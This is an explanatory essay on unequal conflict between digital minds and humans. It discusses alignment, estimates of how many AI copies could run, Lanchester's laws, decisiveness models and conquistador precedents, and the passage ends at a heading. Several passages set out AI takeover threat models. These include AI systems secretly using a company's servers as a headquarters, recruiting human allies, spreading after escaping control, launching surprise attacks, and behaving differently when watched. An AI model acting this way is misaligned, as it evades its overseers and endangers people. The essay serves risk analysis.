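# Power asymmetry and conflict between digital minds and biological humans

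## What are digital minds, and what would make a conflict with humans unequal?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on computers. The term covers artificial intelligence (AI) systems and brain emulations, which are software copies of particular brains, detailed enough to think and act as the originals did. Philosophers, economists and scholars of war have begun to ask what would happen if digital minds became far more capable than biological humans and the two came into conflict. Most of what people know about conflict comes from fights among humans, who think at roughly the same speed, need the same food and die of the same wounds, even in very unequal wars. Humans and digital minds might share none of these traits, and the power asymmetry between them could be greater than between any two armies. Power asymmetry is a large difference between two sides in what each can do to the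 other and what each can do without the other.

### AI systems and brain emulations

AI systems already exist, but brain emulations, which must meet a stricter standard than simulations, do not. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define a simulation as a system that gives the same outputs as the original, by whatever means. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It can copy the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was gone.

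The difference would matter in a conflict because a faithful emulation would keep the original person's loyalties, fears and grudges, so people who knew the original could guess how the copy would behave under pressure. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a hope that AI modeled on the brain would be easier to align with human values. But humans start wars, so the resemblance is only partly reassuring.

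Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the first complete map of a worm's nervous system to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. After the research centre HHMI Janelia released a wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system in 2026, people posted videos of a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code behind such demonstrations and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had over-learned one track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but researchers still cannot work out from that alone how the neurons behave.

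The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* argues that advances in AI could bring it about quickly. If Karnofsky is right, powerful AI will come first and emulations will follow, perhaps soon after. Both would be unusual opponents because anyone with enough hardware could copy them and run them faster.

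### Why the question does not turn on consciousness

Whether any digital mind has experiences is an open question with large moral stakes, but it has little bearing on who would win a conflict, which depends on what each side can do. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, describes consciousness as being about being and intelligence as being about doing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a system that can tell when its overseers are watching, and changes its behaviour accordingly, could be dangerous even if it were completely unconscious. Consciousness and intelligence do seem to go together in animals, although the evidence is somewhat circular because people partly judge which animals are conscious by how clever they are. If the link turned out to be deep, very capable digital minds might tend to be conscious too, but their capability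 would still decide the outcome.

Digital minds can be described as having preferences without assuming that they are conscious. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that a preference can be part of a convenient explanation of how a goal-directed system behaves, and that digital minds could clearly have preferences in that sense. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, takes the same approach in a mathematical model of bargaining between humans and AI, where a population's preferences summarise what its members reliably do. By contrast, Karnofsky assumes that digital people are conscious and have human rights, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that sufficiently exact emulations of human brains would be conscious. Those positions bear on how humans ought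 to treat digital minds, but they do not change how many servers and power stations each side would have in a conflict.

The belief that an AI is conscious could cause harm even if it is false. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), which argues for building AI that is provably not conscious, describes an AI that believes it is conscious and concludes that morality favours AI in every case, even if that means killing all humans. A company that believed its AI was conscious could reason the same way.

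### Conflict, war and alignment

Two sides are in conflict when their aims are incompatible, even if neither uses violence. War is a narrower category, which the philosopher Simon Goldstein defines in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) as large-scale, sustained, violent conflict in pursuit of some goal. Most conflicts never become wars, because war destroys part of what the sides are fighting over.

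How far digital minds and humans would be in conflict at all depends on alignment, the degree to which a digital mind's goals include the good of humans. Mohseni gives the idea a simple form:

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × output toward its own goal + α × human payoff

α is alignment, a number from 0 to 1. At 0, the AI gives up resources only in exchange for something it needs from humans. At 1, it wants exactly what is good for humans, and the conflict disappears. A value such as 0.9 can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the two payoffs. The formula still shows that alignment comes in degrees, and that a digital mind might care somewhat about humans and still want most of what they have.

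Goldstein gives two reasons to expect α to be less than 1. First, AI systems acquire their goals indirectly, through training, so a goal that matched the designers' intentions during training may diverge from them in a new setting. Second, almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, which humans also want. If an AI has no goals beyond those of its owners, Mohseni counts the people who control it as the other side, so an AI that obeys them perfectly can still threaten everyone else.

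A war between humans and digital minds need not look like a war between countries. Most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems living inside existing states with fewer rights than humans would have an obvious motive for one. Even without a government, poorly coordinated systems could wage a guerrilla campaign that disrupted human government. Scattered resistance could also come from humans, if they were the weaker party. Goldstein thinks AI systems could also form something like a government. They might begin with strikes at the companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits them all, then fund forces for their mutual protection, and finally levy taxes. If they won a civil war in a weak state, they would have a state of their own. Goldstein intends the analysis to apply to a single powerful agent, a swarm of identical copies, and a union or corporation of many different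 systems.

### Three tests of a contest of equals

A contest of equals is a conflict in which each side has a real chance of winning and can seriously harm the other. Three tests help determine whether a given conflict fits this definition.

The most obvious measure of inequality is each side's **chance of winning**. Goldstein follows the standard theory of war and equates power with this chance, written *p*. The sides are even if digital minds would win with a probability of 0.5, and humans have almost no chance if that probability is 0.99. The value of *p* depends heavily on what counts as winning, since a side that only has to survive has an easier task than one that has to conquer.

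A side that cannot win may still have the **ability to hurt** its opponent. Mohseni measures the harm to each side as a fraction. For the AI, it is the output lost if bargaining fails, divided by what the AI could produce with all resources and at full productivity. For humans, it is the share of their pre-AI welfare that they would lose. Because the measure is a fraction, humans could keep all their weapons and still lose their power to deter as the digital minds' productive capacity grows. If humans can sabotage 10 units of output, they can destroy half of what digital minds could produce when that total is 20 units, but only 1 percent when it is 1,000.

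The last factor is each side's **ability to live without the other**. Mohseni calls the AI's ability independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the AI can produce nothing unless humans receive enough resources to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. At 1, it can produce everything without them. Humans can also depend on AI. A society that relied on digital minds to run its power grid and hospitals would struggle to switch them off.

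A side can pass one of these tests and fail another. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Humans could not defeat Butler's machines, so the machines pass the test of winning, but they fail the test of living without humans, who must feed them, repair them and build their successors. Butler inferred that the machines would treat people kindly, much as people look after horses and dogs, because without mankind they would be at least as badly off as humans would be without any animals. The inference is reasonable as long as the machines depend on humans, but Butler admitted that this might change, since machines were already helping to make other machines and might in time reproduce on their own.

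### From Butler to decisive strategic advantage

Butler promised humans a comfortable domestication, but ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against the machines. Butler wanted every machine destroyed at once, and wrote that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun. The idea that humans must act early or not at all recurs in later writing. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis (1989) expected the main question in twenty-first-century world politics to be who or what would be the dominant species. De Garis's 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, describes a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines called artilects, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. The Terrans strike first, because the machines would easily defeat humans once built. A later conference paper with the same title predicts billions of deaths by extending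 a curve through the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is very little evidence for such a forecast. The more lasting idea is that the war might be fought between groups of humans, before any machine is strong enough to take part. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, but noted that humans have one advantage, the first move. Bostrom calls the position humans should fear a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough for complete world domination. The online EA Forum's entry on the term, *Decisive strategic advantage*, adds that it depends on the situation, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

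A side with a decisive strategic advantage would almost certainly win a conflict, but it might still depend on the other side. Butler's machines would have had such an advantage and still needed people to stoke their boilers.

### Goldstein's three bands of power

Goldstein sorts AI systems by how their power compares with that of humans. Systems much weaker than humans may have conflicting goals, but they pose little risk. Systems with broadly human-level power could carry out cyberattacks, chemical and biological terrorism or drone attacks, but they would face a hard choice between fighting and bargaining because humans could hit back. Systems dramatically stronger than humans fall outside the theory, because no strategic model is needed to explain the outcome of such a conflict. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side's expected losses from fighting approach zero, so it has less and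 less reason to bargain.

Goldstein's argument about war therefore covers only the middle band. This is a serious limit because Goldstein also expects AI capabilities to keep growing, perhaps in sudden jumps, so digital minds might not stay in that band for long.

Bargaining models may still be useful past the point where Goldstein stops using them. In most of Mohseni's results, conflict does the AI no harm, as in the anthill case. The model still produces results because the AI may need what humans produce or may care about humans. The anthill comparison depends on people not needing ants and mostly not caring about them, as much as on the difference in strength. A digital mind could be strong enough to ignore human weapons and still be years away from running its own mines, chip factories and power plants. Humans would then have something to bargain with, even if they had no hope of winning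 a conflict.

The bands also treat power as a single quantity, but digital minds may be stronger in some kinds of conflict than in others. The same population could be in the top band in a fight over computer networks and in the bottom band in one that required physical action. Goldstein expects digital minds to have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. Biological and chemical weapons may not affect software, for example, and much of the fighting might be over information and control of the internet, where there is almost no record of past wars to learn from.

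## How could advantages in numbers, speed and skill decide a fight?

A digital mind no more talented than an ordinary human could still be a far more dangerous opponent. Computers can copy software, speed it up and restore it after damage, and copies of one mind might cooperate more closely and do research faster than people can. How much these advantages would help in a fight depends on how many minds the available hardware can run and how strongly numbers and skill affect who wins.

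### What software can do that brains cannot

Digital minds' most important advantage is probably that they can be copied. It takes about twenty years to raise and train a human engineer or officer, and each new one takes just as long. Developers train an AI system once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as their hardware allows, each as skilled as the original. Brain emulations could be copied in the same way, so a scan of one good general would provide as many good generals as there were computers to run them. But copies also share weaknesses. A trick that fools one will probably fool them all, whereas people in a human army are suspicious of different things.

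Digital minds could also think faster than humans. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects future systems to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about how many human-level AI systems the world could run, quotes his reasoning that current systems read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. A mind running 100 times faster than a human would have more than three months to think about each day of a war. That would be a large advantage in hacking or planning, but a small one in work limited by physical processes, such as concrete setting or bacteria growing. Speed also takes hardware. A computer that runs one mind at ten times human speed could instead run roughly ten at normal speed, so *Counting AGIs* doesn't count speed separately when it converts hardware into human equivalents. It does multiply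 the number by three because software needs no sleep or leisure.

If an enemy destroys the computer running a digital mind, another computer can load the latest saved copy. Only the memories formed since that copy was made are lost, whereas an air force that loses an experienced pilot loses years of training. Digital minds might therefore accept missions that almost no human would. To eliminate a digital mind permanently, an enemy would have to destroy every saved copy or all the hardware that could run it.

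Whether AI systems could coordinate is harder to judge. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky assumes that they would find a way to work together, perhaps by opening email accounts and writing to each other. One commenter on the LessWrong version thought a million copies would amount to a single AI. Another doubted that systems run by rival companies could trust each other at all. Any method that let one AI check another's intentions would also help human overseers, who could read the emails, or pose as an AI and ask about the plan. This is a good objection to an alliance between systems from different developers. Exact copies of one system have less need to check each other's intentions, although copies with different instructions and experiences might still develop different intentions.

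Faster research could add to all the other advantages. Karnofsky describes a feedback loop in which AI systems find ways to use computing power more efficiently, so the same hardware can run more of them, and they then do more research. But in a July 2026 report in *Economic impact of AI*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must be done in order, no number of researchers can finish it more than ten times faster. Running each researcher faster would shorten those steps too, until the slowest one was a physical experiment.

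### Karnofsky's estimate of the number of minds

Karnofsky argues that digital minds could defeat humanity through numbers alone. Many other arguments about AI takeover rely on superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of any human, but his does not. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will own enough hardware to run a great many copies as soon as training ends.

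The estimate uses two figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which compares the computing needs of AI with those of the brain. Training takes 10^30 operations, and running one mind takes 10^14 operations a second. The rest is division:

10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds of thinking

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^16 seconds is about 300 million years of thinking, or 300 million minds running for one year. Karnofsky notes that this is over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. Three hundred million is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The AI systems could then earn money to rent more hardware, which might take their number into the billions.

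The estimate is for a total amount of thinking, so the number of minds running at any one moment depends on how fast the developer can use the computing budget. If the training run had lasted 100 days, the same machines could run about 1.2 billion minds at once. Karnofsky's inputs were fairly cautious. He assumed that running a mind takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, which makes the population larger. But he also assumed an early arrival date, around 2036, and therefore a small training run, which makes it smaller. Cotra's central figures would give a larger population overall.

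### Objections to the estimate

The result is very sensitive to the cost of running one mind, which nobody knows. *Counting AGIs* compares several ways of estimating how many human-level systems one developer could run. These are some of its figures for 2030, most of which treat ten words a second as the output of one human professional:

| Assumption | Human equivalents in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Running costs rise in proportion to training costs | about 8,000 |
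| A leading company's likely stock of chips, running a much larger model than GPT-4 | about 20 million |
| One mind needs 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the brain | about 22 million |
| Running costs stay flat as systems improve | about 6 billion |

The highest figure is more than 700,000 times the lowest. *Counting AGIs* considers the lowest the least plausible and puts the likely range between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods giving figures in the upper part. But all these figures assume that an AI needs no more words of reasoning than a person to solve a problem. If it needed a thousand times as many, the populations would be a thousand times smaller.

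This possibility became more serious after Karnofsky wrote, because developers began improving their systems by letting them reason for longer before answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same hardware can do only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million minds would then fall to 3 million. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study them while they were still rare.

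Expensive reasoning could delay the growth of a huge population of digital minds but is unlikely to prevent it, and the delay might be short. Epoch AI found that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the decline would offset a hundredfold increase in running costs in less than two years.

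Another criticism is that Karnofsky's starting figure counts too little hardware. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argued that a company with human-level AI could outbid every other customer for computing power, since it could turn that power directly into revenue. An AI system that had escaped human control might also try to spread to most of the world's computers. The relevant hardware would then be nearly all that exists, rather than what one developer had used for training. Karnofsky also expects this kind of growth, so the disagreement is mostly about how long it would take.

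The gap between training and running costs may not last. One commenter on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* was suspicious of it and tried another method. For the language models of the time, spending as much on running a model as on training it would produce roughly as much text as the model had read in training. For GPT-3, that was a large fraction of the text on the internet. The commenter largely came to agree with Karnofsky, but expected the population of digital minds to level off as developers ran out of new text to train on, while the quality of each mind kept improving.

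### How many agents existing chips could run

Newer estimates are based on current chip production. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that a company like OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million, so even the estimate's order of magnitude was very uncertain.

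*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the whole industry could run, where an agent is one continuously running session of an AI model that can carry out tasks. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips factories can make, so Li and Bye used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate the number of chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They estimated that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

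The world's capacity to run agents is also growing quickly. In November 2026, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it had grown 4.6-fold, while raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which run agents more efficiently.

These figures make Karnofsky's estimate seem much less far-fetched. Karnofsky imagined hundreds of millions of digital minds around 2036, and chips shipped by the end of 2027 may be able to run about that many. The comparison is loose, though. Karnofsky counted minds that could do any job a person can do from a computer, and assumed that a single developer owned all the hardware. Li and Bye count hours of work by agents of varying quality, on chips that belong to many competing companies, and delays in building data centres could leave some of those chips idle. Their figures are good evidence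 that hardware will not keep digital minds scarce, but much weaker evidence about how much fighting power those minds would have.

### Lanchester's laws

The best-known way of turning numbers and skill into victory comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published it during the First World War. Suppose that B blue fighters face R red fighters. Each blue fighter puts b red fighters out of action per day, and each red fighter does the same to r blue fighters. If everyone can aim at any enemy, a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

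Blue's daily losses = r × R

Red's daily losses = b × B

As the battle goes on, bB² falls at a rate of 2b × B × (r × R), and rR² falls at a rate of 2r × R × (b × B). These rates are equal, so the difference between the two quantities never changes:

bB² − rR² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, a side's strength is the individual effectiveness of its fighters times the square of their number. Blue therefore wins if bB² is larger than rR² at the start, where b and r are individual effectiveness and B and R are the numbers of fighters. If red has ten times as many fighters, each blue fighter must be slightly more than 100 times as effective as a red one for blue to win. At exactly 100 times, the two armies wear each other down to nothing, according to *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008).

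The linear law applies when extra fighters cannot all join in. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes it as a series of one-on-one duels under "ancient conditions". In a narrow pass, a swordsman at the back of the crowd has nobody to fight. If D duels are under way at any moment, blue's daily losses are r × D and red's are b × D, so bB and rR fall at the same rate:

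bB − rR = constant

Under the linear law, the outnumbered side needs only ten times the effectiveness to match ten times the numbers. The law also holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does, because each shell hits more people when the area holds more of them. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear laws to ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

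Losses differ greatly under the two laws, even when all the fighters are equally good. If 1,000 fighters meet 100, the larger army loses 100 under the linear law but only about five under the square law, since √(1,000² − 100²) is about 995. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that a modest increase in an army's size can make up for poor skills under the square law but not under the linear law.

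A hundredfold advantage in effectiveness is more plausible than it sounds, because effectiveness combines attack and defence. Fighters who are ten times as deadly as their opponents and ten times as hard to put out of action are a hundred times as effective. Digital minds might achieve something like this in a fight over computer networks if they worked much faster than human defenders and could be restored from backup.

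The laws also suggest how digital minds should use their hardware. Suppose that effectiveness is proportional to thinking speed, and that the same computers could run either 1,000 minds at human speed or 100 minds at ten times human speed. Under the linear law, the two forces are equally strong. Under the square law, the 1,000 slower minds are ten times as strong, because strength grows with the square of numbers but only in proportion to speed. It is unclear which law would apply to hacking. A thousand copies attacking a thousand different systems would all be useful, but a thousand copies searching one program might all find the same flaw, in which case most of them would add nothing, like the swordsmen at the back.

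Hiding can also help a small group hold out against much larger numbers. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* includes a mixed case in which one side aims while the other can only fire into an area. A hidden force can aim, but its enemy must search or shoot at random, and finds it harder to hit anyone as the hidden force shrinks. Humans dispersed across the countryside or digital minds running unnoticed on ordinary servers might benefit from this.

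Researchers have tested Lanchester's equations against Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes, with mixed results. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that the square law predicted German strength at Kursk less accurately than guessing the average would have. It did better at Iwo Jima, where the Japanese garrison was cut off on a small island and fought almost to the last man, much as the equations assume. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* attributes the generally disappointing results to chance events, which make real combat far more uncertain than the equations allow. The equations help show why numbers can matter more than skill, but they predict individual battles poorly.

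### From force to the chance of winning

In Lanchester's equations, the stronger side always wins. Economists allow for luck by using a contest success function, which turns each side's force into a probability:

p = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

F1 and F2 are the forces of the two sides, p is the chance that side 1 wins, and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly an advantage in force raises the chance of winning. If m were 0, force would make no difference and each side would have an even chance. As m grows, the result approaches Lanchester's certainty. The table shows the stronger side's chance of winning:

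| Advantage in force | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999999 |

A side with a tenfold advantage still loses about one fight in four when m is 0.5, but only one in a thousand when m is 3. To reach a 99 percent chance of winning, a side needs about 9,800 times its opponent's force at m = 0.5, 99 times at m = 1, and less than five times at m = 3. People who agree about how powerful digital minds will be can therefore disagree about whether humans would have a chance, because they expect different values of m.

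The economist Jack Hirshleifer used the two world wars to show what decisiveness depends on. In the trenches of the First World War, machine guns favoured the defender, and even a large advantage in men and shells gained little ground, so m was low. In the Second World War, tanks and aircraft let an attacker concentrate force quickly and use a local advantage to collapse the enemy's line, so m was higher.

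In a conflict with digital minds, m could be high or low, and nobody has measured it. If one successful attack gave the winner control of most of the world's computers, m would be very high. If the winner had to search every forest and basement for survivors, m would be lower, at least if surviving counted as not losing.

### The paradox of power

So far, each side's force has been fixed. In "The Paradox of Power" (1991), Hirshleifer let the two sides divide their resources between fighting and production. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, and the contest success function determines each side's share, so p now stands for a share of the pot instead of a chance of winning. Hirshleifer found that the poorer side often catches up with the richer side instead of falling further behind.

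This happens because the poorer side gives up less by fighting. Its work would add little to total output, so it does better to fight for a larger share of what the other side produces. The richer side loses more by moving resources out of production, because it keeps much of what it produces. When m is 1 and the richer side has at most three times the poorer side's resources, the two put equal amounts into fighting and end up with equal incomes.

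A tenfold gap is too large for the poorer side to catch up completely, but it can still gain a great deal. Suppose that one side starts with 10 units of resources and the other with 1, and that each makes its best choice given what the other does. The poorer side puts everything into fighting in all four cases below:

| Decisiveness | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
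| m = 0.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 1 |
| m = 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 to 1 |
| m = 3 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 10 to 1 |
| m = 5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 21 to 1 |

When decisiveness (m) is 1, the poorer side more than doubles its starting resources. At m = 3, it loses over a quarter of them, and the gap between the sides stays at about ten to one. At m = 5, the gap roughly doubles. When decisiveness is high, the richer side can win almost all the contested resources by putting slightly more into fighting than the poorer side has in total. The poorer side cannot respond because it is already putting everything it has into fighting.

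The paradox offers some hope for humans facing richer digital minds, but it depends on both sides getting the same force from the same resources. If digital minds got ten times as much force from each unit, then even at m = 1 humans would end up with about 0.9 units and the ratio would be about nine to one. Hirshleifer's model also assumes that the poorer side survives to collect its share, but digital minds that could permanently disarm humans would have no reason to leave them a share.

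### What the models leave out

Lanchester's equations assume that both armies are already shooting, so they don't account for surprise attacks. If an army of 1,000 loses 900 fighters before it can respond, it no longer outnumbers an army of 100, and under the square law its strength has fallen by 99 percent. Digital minds could try a surprise attack by disabling communications and weapons all at once, while humans could try cutting the power to data centres, which are large, fixed targets.

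Deception could make the numbers impossible even to estimate. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that appear to work for a company while secretly using its servers as a headquarters, recruiting human allies and buying property in those allies' names. Humans would not know how many opponents they had, and might not know that a conflict had begun. p would then depend more on how well people monitored their own computers than on the size of their armies.

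The equations also count every enemy loss as a gain, which is wrong when one side depends on the other, as Butler's machines did. Until robots could run the power supply, digital minds would have to avoid killing too many of the people who ran it, which could rule out their most effective weapons.

New weapons could change the balance during a war, but Lanchester's model treats the effectiveness of each side's fighters (b and r) as constant. Under the square law, a weapon that makes each fighter ten times as effective helps an army about as much as tripling its size. A disease that killed humans but had no effect on software would give digital minds a far larger advantage, because human soldiers could not shoot back at it, however many there were.

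Finally, the models apply only if there are two clearly separated sides. Humans would presumably use their own AI systems for defence, and if those stayed loyal, large numbers of digital minds would be fighting for humanity. Karnofsky doubts that this balance of power would help if AI systems collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. Critics in the LessWrong comments expect companies to oversee their AI systems closely, largely with the help of other AI systems, and think a united revolt is unlikely. This disagreement matters more than the exact number of copies, because 300 million digital minds divided evenly between the sides would give neither an advantage in numbers.

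## What do history's unequal wars show?

When the Spanish adventurer Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521, nearly all his soldiers were native Mexicans. Who fought on which side mattered more in that war than how many Spaniards had landed. People who think a small group of digital minds could take over the world often cite the conquest of Mexico. Those who expect humans to hold out can point to Vietnam or Algeria, where much weaker sides outlasted great powers. Enough cases are on record to test both ideas, although all of them were wars between humans.

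### Three conquests by small forces

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo collected three early sixteenth-century cases in which small European forces took control of very large regions.

Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. On his way inland, Cortés fought some local peoples and recruited others who resented Aztec rule. When the emperor received him in the capital, Cortés took him hostage and governed through him. Cortés's expedition was illegal, so a Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In the summer of 1520, the people of Tenochtitlán rose up and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. The remaining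 Spaniards sheltered in Tlaxcala and launched a general uprising against the Aztecs while smallpox spread through the country. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was larger than the Aztecs' and was suffering from a plague and a civil war. The emperor, Atahualpa, had an army of tens of thousands nearby, but he came to meet Pizarro with only his retinue. The Spaniards killed the retinue, captured the emperor, made him give orders to his people for months, and then murdered him. Some Inca generals helped them take the capital, Cuzco. A later puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake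 the city. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572.

In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, then the centre of world commerce. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In 1511 a force of roughly that size took Malacca, which had some 20,000 defenders by Portuguese accounts. His enemies had gunpowder too, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did, though Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better. Kokotajlo treats the plan as complete by 1513, which slightly overstates his success, since Afonso failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515. Portugal still achieved a remarkable amount for such a small country.

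### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to answer people who reason that an AI starting out in one laboratory would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over, and so would need some godlike technology such as swarms of microscopic robots. The conquistadors had no such technology, controlled a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked, and spent much of their time fighting each other. Their technology was better than their enemies', but Kokotajlo thinks the gap was too small to explain the results. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and full training in its use would have conquered Mexico.

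Kokotajlo also credits the conquerors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Incas had never dealt with invaders from overseas and did not expect a guest to kidnap the emperor. Kokotajlo admits that no AI would have experience of taking over a world, but suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that. This is a guess, since human diplomatic judgement seems to come partly from practice, and nobody knows how well reading about diplomacy would substitute for practising it.

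In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as persuading people to obey you. A conqueror wins a battle, gains allies, uses them in the next battle, and becomes the ruler whom everyone expects everyone else to accept. This is the most useful part of the argument because it explains how Cortés's 500 men became an army of 100,000. Anyone who compared the two sides' forces in April 1519 would have badly misjudged who would win. An AI might gain power in the same way, by advising one human faction until the AI became the real ruler.

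The claim that the technical advantage was modest is more doubtful. The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, while the Aztecs fought on foot with weapons edged in volcanic glass. When an audience member suggested that armour had made the Spaniards almost invulnerable, Kokotajlo replied that many of them had swapped it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He added that the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. The gap was small compared with the advantage microscopic robots would give, but large by the standards of sixteenth-century war. The two sides' weapons were similar only in Afonso's case.

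### Disease and allies

The main objection to Kokotajlo's reading is that the conquests were mostly due to disease. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It reached Mexico in 1520, and the Aztecs had no immunity. Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this criticism and limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the concession after reading three histories of the conquests.

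One defence of his view is that if an epidemic kills nine people in ten, an empire that outnumbered its invaders by thousands to one still outnumbers them by hundreds to one, so something else must explain its defeat. The reply is that strength doesn't fall in proportion to population. An army that loses even a quarter of its members at random, including officers, may stop functioning, and so may a state whose farmers and tax collectors are dying. The disagreement is about how quickly organisation breaks down as people die, and it remains unsettled.

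The order of events in Mexico gives Kokotajlo some support. Before the epidemic, Cortés had already beaten larger forces, won over Tlaxcala and captured the emperor. But the Aztecs had also driven him out of the capital, and he took it only after smallpox had struck. The conquest of Peru had no disease-free period to examine. Afonso had no help from disease, but he wanted ports and never tried to rule the interior. So none of the three cases shows a small force conquering all of a large, healthy empire. This offers humans limited reassurance, because digital minds might be able to start an epidemic themselves.

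Local allies are the other rival explanation, although Kokotajlo counts them as part of his own. He puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98 percent. Readers of the talk pointed out that there was no single native side. Mexico contained many mutually hostile peoples who wanted help against the strongest local power, and for the Tlaxcalans the fall of Tenochtitlán was a victory over an old enemy. The Spaniards then governed largely through existing elites and tribute systems, so in places they replaced one empire with another. They broke treaties with their allies, but the Tlaxcalans kept a better status than the peoples they had helped to defeat. Joining Cortés may have been a sensible choice for each city even if it led to all of them losing their independence.

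These cases are also famous successes, and other expeditions failed. Kokotajlo, when asked about the failures, guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties of conquistadors had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Juan Ponce de León tried to found a colony in Florida in 1521 and died of a wound he received there. Kokotajlo answers that the Spaniards beat the two largest empires in the Americas at the first attempt, which is hard to explain by luck. That's a fair answer, but two wins against states weakened by the same disease are a very small sample.

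### Omdurman, Isandlwana and Adwa

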